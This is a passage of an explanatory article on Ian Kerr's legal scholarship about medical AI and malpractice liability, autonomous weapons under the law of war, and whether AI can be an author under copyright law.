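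English courts may be able to help such patients. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) notes that judges can draw inferences against a party that should have kept evidence and did not. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court looked more favorably on the claimant's evidence. If a hospital does not record what its software recommended and how the doctor responded, a court could likewise look more favorably on the patient's evidence.

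### How malpractice law could push doctors out

In health law, a substitute decision maker decides for a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. In *AIs as Substitute Decision Makers*, Kerr (2018) noted that health providers were moving away from this practice and toward helping patients decide for themselves. His article with Froomkin and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau is about how the law might take decisions away from doctors.

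Froomkin and colleagues assumed that a machine-learning system would someday diagnose some illnesses measurably better than human specialists. American negligence law would then push hospitals to use it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found it negligent for a tugboat to sail without a working radio that could receive storm warnings, even though tugboats did not generally carry one. Doctors long escaped this rule because courts compared them with other doctors in similar places, but by 2009 almost half the states had adopted an ordinary standard of reasonable care. Courts began to expect X-rays for fractures soon after the technology appeared. Software can spread faster because a hospital can send scans to a computer anywhere.

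Once the machine sets the standard, a doctor's safest course is nearly always to agree with it, because a doctor who follows it and is wrong has usually met the standard, while one who wrongly overrides it faces a serious malpractice risk. Hospitals would at first pay for both the machine and the specialist. To save money, they would then give each specialist more diagnoses to check, until the checks meant little and insurers saw no reason to pay for them. Medical students would respond by choosing other fields. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had already said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, a view that Froomkin and colleagues considered extreme.

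The loss of specialists would matter most when the machine needed to learn something new. These systems learn from examples that experts have labeled, such as thousands of scans marked "tumor" or "no tumor". If a company invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist can read the new images with little difficulty, but the machine needs a new set of labeled examples, and there may be few radiologists left to label them. Sometimes the old system can do the labeling. For example, a technician can photograph the same mole with an old camera and a new one, then attach the old system's diagnosis to the new picture. Doing this with CT scans would expose many patients to a second dose of radiation.

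The risk grows if the machine also chooses treatments. If it always prescribes the same drug for a certain cancer, doctors will never collect data showing that radiation would have worked better. The article mentions a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die, which implied that they could be treated as outpatients. These patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which they would not have received as outpatients. Froomkin and colleagues used "diagnostic monoculture" for a medical system that has standardized on one mechanized approach to diagnosis. They claimed that nobody could be confident its accuracy would stay high or keep improving, though they did not claim it must decline, and that too few experts might remain to notice a problem.

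The economist Brad DeLong disagreed in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2018), a short Equitable Growth blog post about a draft. He argued that doctors cannot drop out of the process, because diagnoses are human categories and doctors judge afterward whether a patient was put in the right one. He thought the problem would arise only much later, when machines recommended treatments without being able to explain why.

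Froomkin and colleagues agreed that treatment was the more distant and more serious danger, but their article also contains a reply about diagnosis. Checking afterward can catch a false alarm, because a surgeon may operate and find no tumor. But a missed tumor can take years to become apparent, and the patient may die of something else first. DeLong is right that somebody will eventually recognize most cancers, but that person may still be unable to tell whether the cancer was already visible on an early scan, a skill needed to produce the next machine's training data.

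### Choosing a remedy

Froomkin and colleagues wanted a remedy that addressed cost as well as malpractice law, since a hospital that no longer fears lawsuits may still replace its specialists to save money. A tax on medical AI would raise its cost, but it would also raise patients' bills or discourage hospitals from buying more accurate diagnoses. They had more sympathy for a tax that paid for a small corps of expert radiologists, who would audit the systems and label new data. They did not know how to set the size of such a corps or recruit good people to it.

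They also rejected a return to local standards of care because it could slow the adoption of other medical advances, and hospitals would still want the savings. A broad exception to malpractice law, under which failing to use AI was never negligent, would not make the savings less attractive either, and it would remove a reason to use a tool that helps patients. A narrower exception came closer to what they wanted. Doctors would still have to consult the machine, but they would be liable for overruling it only if they were grossly negligent. However, doctors with this much protection might overrule it too often.

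They settled on defining the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor. A doctor who overrode the machine would be neither automatically negligent nor specially protected, and would have to defend the decision on its facts. Courts would work out over time what "meaningful" requires.

Kerr and his co-authors acknowledged the rule's drawbacks. Hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor, and some people might be unable to afford care that a machine alone could have provided. Doctors might not catch enough errors to produce useful training data. The authors also conceded that the rule had "more than enough of a whiff of the Luddite" and would need regular revision.

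Millar and Kerr's figures show how serious the data problem is. A machine that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases gives doctors at most 100 chances to correct it, and one that is right in 990 gives them at most ten. Wrongly overruling a correct diagnosis produces no useful training data and may harm the patient. Kerr had argued in the earlier chapter that doctors should defer for the sake of their current patient, but he now also wanted them to stay involved for the sake of later patients. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledged that these interests need balancing, but did not say how much risk a present patient should bear. In this respect, the corps of radiologists looks better than they allowed, because its members could read scans in parallel with the machine without changing anyone's treatment.

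### The forecast and the evidence so far

Watson never became an expert robot in medicine. Froomkin and colleagues recount that the University of Texas's cancer center canceled its flagship Watson project after cost overruns and trouble with incompatible records. Another version, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center, made unsafe recommendations after training on hypothetical patients. It relied on what a committee of the center's doctors said they would prescribe, so it had little chance of surpassing them. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson for marketing and in the hope that it would improve. In 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners. These failures do not undermine Millar and Kerr's definition of an expert robot, because it requires strong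 evidence, which hospitals did not have when they bought Watson.

The case for relying on newer systems is stronger. Berz cites a Microsoft system that diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of case studies correctly, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. In a 2025 Max Planck study of about 2,100 written cases, groups of AI models beat 85 percent of the doctors, and groups that mixed people and AI did even better because people and AI made different mistakes. But real patients are messier than written cases, and Berz also cites tests in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

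A trial that enrolled more than 100,000 Swedish women supports combining the two. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported on in 2025, radiologists working with AI found 29 percent more cancers than pairs of radiologists working in the usual way, and had 44 percent fewer readings to do. But Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The losses tended to come when the AI alone was better than the people alone, the situation Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau were planning for.

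Their remedy also assumes that the reviewing doctor stays skilled. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). At four Polish centers, experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during some examinations. In examinations without AI, they found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. If the result holds up, keeping doctors in the loop will not be enough to preserve their skill, and they will need regular practice without the machine.

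The predicted collapse in demand for radiologists has not happened. Hinton said in the mid-2010s that deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and hire them.

Malpractice law has also moved more slowly than the article suggested it might. In England, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, unless that practice is illogical. Berz argues that better average performance does not by itself create a duty to use AI or follow its advice. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one treating the patient, and it may do worse for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. Berz would recognize a duty only if regulators have approved the system, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and doctors can understand in clinical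 terms why it produced a given result. A doctor who then departed from its advice would have to give reasons.

This may only delay the outcome that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau feared, since Berz accepts that AI may eventually become part of ordinary competence. The demand for an understandable result also seems too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they help. Berz answers that drug regulators insist on clearer proof than AI regulators do, but that is a reason to run better trials, and the Swedish trial shows that researchers can do so.

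Froomkin and colleagues noted that a single-payer health system like Canada's might set rules on when AI may replace doctors, whereas the United States relies heavily on lawsuits to shape medical practice. *Robots and Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Kerr, Millar and Corriveau, 2017), a chapter in a Canadian health-law textbook, discussed systems whose behavior emerges from learning. A patient who sues may find it hard to prove that such a system was defective when its designers wanted it to go beyond its original programming. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina (2020) were less worried, and argued that existing Canadian law is usually enough to determine who is responsible when medical AI causes harm.

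## Killing and authorship as human roles, 2013–2019

Kerr did not extend his argument about expert machines to weapons. In *Keep Killer Robots Fictional* (2014), an editorial for the *Ottawa Citizen*, he wrote that letting cars drive themselves might simply be a matter of safety and evidence, but he opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, even if they worked.

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, regardless of who started it. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Military necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and it never excuses breaking the other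 rules.

Kerr wrote that to meet these requirements, a robot would itself have to tell combatants from civilians, judge whether each use of force was proportional, and understand the operation well enough to know whether force was necessary. He thought no robot could do this in the foreseeable future, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) had reached a similar conclusion.

These tests are stricter than the law, which places its duties on the people who attack. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), separated weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that someone uses unlawfully. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related argument that critics have misunderstood what distinction requires. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship on the open sea does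 not need to recognize a civilian. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Kerr's doubts are stronger for weapons used in towns, where civilians are present.

### What a new weapon makes necessary

In *Asleep at the Switch?* (2016) and *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?* (2018), Kerr and the legal scholar Katie Szilagyi also made an argument that would still apply if engineers solved all these problems. The second title alludes to an Isaac Asimov story in which machines have quietly taken over running the world economy.

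Kerr and Szilagyi start from the fact that a commander cannot call an impossible mission necessary. When a new weapon makes the mission possible, the mission can begin to look necessary, and so can the force it involves. The advantage the commander now expects also counts in the proportionality test, where a larger advantage can justify more civilian harm. They therefore called autonomous weapons a "force multiplier" of military necessity, borrowing the military's term for anything that lets the same troops achieve more. The normative pull that Millar and Kerr had described comes from good evidence, whereas this one comes merely from the mission being possible.

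Suppose an enemy hides 40 mobile rocket launchers around a town. Each comes out, fires and disappears within five minutes. Pilots can reach only four in a month, and the army expects each strike to kill three civilians. If three deaths are not excessive compared with the value of destroying a launcher, the army can lawfully make all four strikes, with 12 expected civilian deaths. The army then buys drones that circle the town and attack any launcher they recognize. The drones are more precise, so the army expects only one civilian death per strike, but they reach 36 launchers. Each drone strike is easier to justify than any of the pilots' strikes, but the expected civilian deaths triple to 36.

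The drones have also changed what the army thinks it needs to do. When it could reach only four launchers, it had to rely on shelters, interceptors or a ceasefire to deal with the rest. Once it can destroy nearly all of them, a commander who leaves them alone has to explain why.

But the 32 extra launchers would have gone on firing. If each would have killed two people, destroying them saves 64 people and kills 24. Kerr and Szilagyi gave a good reason to expect that the same rules will permit more force, but more force is not always bad.

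Kerr and Szilagyi concluded that technological neutrality, the assumption that a legal rule can apply unchanged to any technology, is unsafe in war because the rules come to allow more force while their wording stays the same. ICRC (2025) describes the existing rules as "technology neutral", meaning that they cover autonomous weapons without mentioning them. Kerr and Szilagyi could accept that claim, and the ICRC has itself called for new binding rules on these weapons.

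Better technology can also make the existing rules stricter. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons, so an army that owns more precise drones may no longer be free to send pilots. Because a robot has no life to protect, it can also wait to see whether a man is armed in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot, which reduces the force that is necessary.

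If the force-multiplier argument justified a ban, it would also justify banning nearly every useful new weapon, including the more precise ones. An arms depot next to a hospital would be off limits to a commander with only unguided bombs. Guided bombs make the depot a lawful target, but few people would want armies to go back to unguided ones.

A guided bomb needs a crew or an operator, so an army's supply of trained people limits how many attacks it can make. A swarm of autonomous drones removes much of that limit, which is a reason to restrict where armies use such weapons and how many they launch, and to count total harm. When a government reviews a new weapon, it asks whether its forces can use the weapon lawfully, so in the example it would miss the tripled death toll.

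### Whether a person has to decide

Kerr also had a moral objection, which did not depend on how much force the law allows. In *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice* (2015), he explained why he had signed an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons, along with more than 16,000 AI researchers and others. He wrote that delegating life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line" and that playing Russian roulette with other people's lives "can never be justified merely on the basis of efficacy."

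Kerr used "efficacy" for two different things. He was partly answering people who said a ban would not work because somebody would build the weapons anyway. He quoted Justice Charles Gonthier of the Supreme Court of Canada, who had written in another context that it is wrong to "throw up our hands" because technology makes bans hard to enforce. That is a good answer, since no law stops every offender.

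The remark about Russian roulette concerns how well the weapons work, but Kerr did not discuss the deaths that a ban would lead to if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. If soldiers wrongly kill five civilians in every 100 raids and a machine would kill two, a ban leads to three more deaths per 100 raids. Someone can consistently accept those deaths, as many people accept that a ban on torture may lead to deaths. But they need to explain why having a human make the decision justifies the additional deaths, and Kerr only asserts in his editorial that it does.

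Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that taking a life is so grave that a human being should decide afresh each time. Heller, a professor of international law, replied to Heyns and other critics in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argued that a weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so those people, not the weapon, have decided to kill. He also thought that critics were comparing machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, when real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He expected that autonomous weapons would eventually obey the law of war better than people ever have.

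Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answered that writing rules for targets nobody can foresee is a different decision from choosing to fire at a particular person. They are right, but the difference is smaller than it sounds, because an artillery crew often fires at coordinates without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic point out that such a crew still understands what killing means, but so does the officer who launches a drone.

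They did better when they asked what targeting systems do in practice. Project Maven, an American military system, sifts large amounts of data and proposes targets for people to approve. Schwarz and Renic cite an account in which officers could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

This fits Kerr and Szilagyi's prediction that armies will use the capacity a new system gives them, though fast approval does not show that any particular strike was unnecessary. It also raises a problem for Kerr's remedy, meaningful human control, because people were approving Maven's targets. If 45 seconds and a click count as such control, demanding it achieves little. Heller would replace that demand with "meaningful human certification", under which people vouch for a weapon before its use instead of supervising each attack. Certification could catch a weapon that often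 mistakes civilians for soldiers, but it would not limit the number of lawful strikes.

The objection Heller found most persuasive was that a democracy's government will find it easier to go to war if machines spare its soldiers, and perhaps foreign civilians as well. Kerr had warned of this in 2014. Heller observed that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so he considered it an objection to modern warfare more than to autonomous weapons.

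### The campaign for a ban

In 2014, Kerr made four modest requests of the Canadian government: a national moratorium on using killer robots, a commitment to uphold international law and strengthen it if necessary, openness about how the military reviews and tests such weapons, and participation in the international debate.

On November 2, 2017, Kerr and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup published *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. They wanted Canada to become the 20th country to support a ban on weapons that remove meaningful human control over choosing targets and using lethal force. They also wanted Canada to announce its support at a UN meeting in Geneva later that month and then work toward a treaty. Their model was the Ottawa Treaty on landmines,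 an earlier Canadian initiative. BetaKit's *Canadian AI experts urge for global ban on killer robots* reported 200 signatures from AI researchers when the letter came out, and the University of Ottawa's page later listed more than 650 signatories.

Canada did not endorse a ban in Geneva. In December 2019, a few months after Kerr's death, Trudeau instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Canadian policy has since been narrower. In March 2023 Canada joined the United States, Britain and four other countries in proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and to regulate the rest. The proposal would allow weapons that comply, which are the kind Kerr and Szilagyi were worried about.

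The wider talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Governments have held them for more than a decade, partly in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the 2017 Geneva meeting. The ICRC notes that in 2019 the treaty's members reaffirmed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. This leaves open Kerr and Szilagyi's objection, which was about how much force that law permits. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty. The ICRC also warns that the limits on where armies use these weapons, and against what, are loosening.

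### What an author must be

Kerr also doubted that good results alone qualify a machine for some peaceful roles. In *Chief Justice John Roberts Is a Robot*, he and the constitutional scholar Carissima Mathen imagined that the head of the US Supreme Court was a machine. They used the story to ask whether sound rulings are enough to make something a judge, or whether a judge must also take part in law as a human practice.

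Kerr wrote about authorship with Carys Craig, a copyright scholar at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. They circulated a draft of *The Death of the AI Author* in 2019 and published it in the *Ottawa Law Review* in 2021. Other scholars were asking whether programs had become independent enough to count as authors. Craig and Kerr thought no improvement in the programs could matter, because the idea of a machine author is a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's classic example of such a mistake is a visitor to Oxford who has seen all the colleges and then asks where the university is.

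Craig and Kerr criticized the idea of the romantic author, a lone genius who creates something new. Literary critics had long objected to this idea because writers take their language, forms and many of their ideas from other people. If an author were simply a source of new works, a program that produced new works could fairly be called an author. Craig and Kerr argued that anyone who rejects the romantic author must also reject the AI author. They saw authorship as a form of communication in which an author addresses other people, responds to what they have said, and develops as a person by doing so.

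For example, a widow who receives a letter of condolence learns that a friend has been thinking about her. If a program sends her the same sentences without anyone asking it to, nobody has offered her condolences, however well written the sentences are. This is why Kerr could say that the mistake was not about what machines can do.

Progress in AI is nonetheless relevant to whether a machine can be an author. If an author needs a self that develops through relations with others, then whether a machine could have one is partly a question of fact. Kerr had argued in *Schrödinger's Robot* that machines can form beliefs, so he was willing to credit them with some human capacities. Current systems can also discuss their own poems and revise them in response to criticism. This does not show that they mean anything by what they write, but anyone who denies that they do now needs an argument about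 how the systems work as well as a definition of authorship.

### Copyright in AI output

If Craig and Kerr are right, a work with no human author has no author at all. Copyright would not protect it, so anyone could copy it. A person who uses AI as a tool could still own what they expressed through it.

Annemarie Bridy, a law professor, had used the same attack on the romantic author to argue the other way. Her *Coding Creativity* (2012) contends that all creativity is algorithmic, so computer-generated works are less foreign to copyright than they appear. If human writers also recombine what they have absorbed, they differ less from a program.

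Existing law strengthens the opposing case. American copyright law treats an employer as the author of what its employees write at work, even though a corporation has no self to develop. Britain's 1988 copyright statute treated the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Legislators can therefore give somebody rights in AI output without believing that a machine communicates or that its owner wrote anything. Kerr would have recognized this as a legal fiction, the subject of his dissertation. Craig and Kerr's theory of authorship cannot rule out such rights, but there is a practical reason not to grant them. Copyright encourages new works by restricting what everyone else may do, and little encouragement is needed when a program can make a thousand pictures in an hour.

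American law matches Craig and Kerr's conclusion, though mostly for narrower reasons. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The judges relied on the statute, which among other things ties the length of copyright to the author's life, so they did not need a theory of authorship. People can still claim copyright in their own contributions. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the individual pictures, which an AI system had generated.

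Canadian law is less settled. The Supreme Court of Canada requires a work to result from an author's "skill and judgment", which need not be creative but must be more than mechanical. The government has consulted on copyright and generative AI, but its 2025 report on the responses showed no consensus, according to UBC's *Can a Machine be an Author?*

The test case concerns *Suryast*, a sunset photograph that an AI program reworked in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In 2021 the Indian lawyer Ankit Sahni registered it in Canada with the program, RAGHAV, as co-author. The registration proves little, because the Canadian office charges $63 and does not examine the work. The US office, which does examine works, refused to register it. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at Kerr's university, has asked the Federal Court to strike out the Canadian registration. It argues that an author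 must be human, that software cannot exercise skill and judgment, and that Sahni supplied only an idea, which copyright does not protect.

The court may never reach those questions. In *Does Being Interested In Whether AI Can Be An Author* (2026), the copyright lawyer Howard Knopf doubts that CIPPIC has the right to bring the case, because nobody has copied the picture and Sahni accepts the clinic's account of the facts. The court allowed Music Publishers Canada to make submissions in June 2026, and the case was still pending in July.
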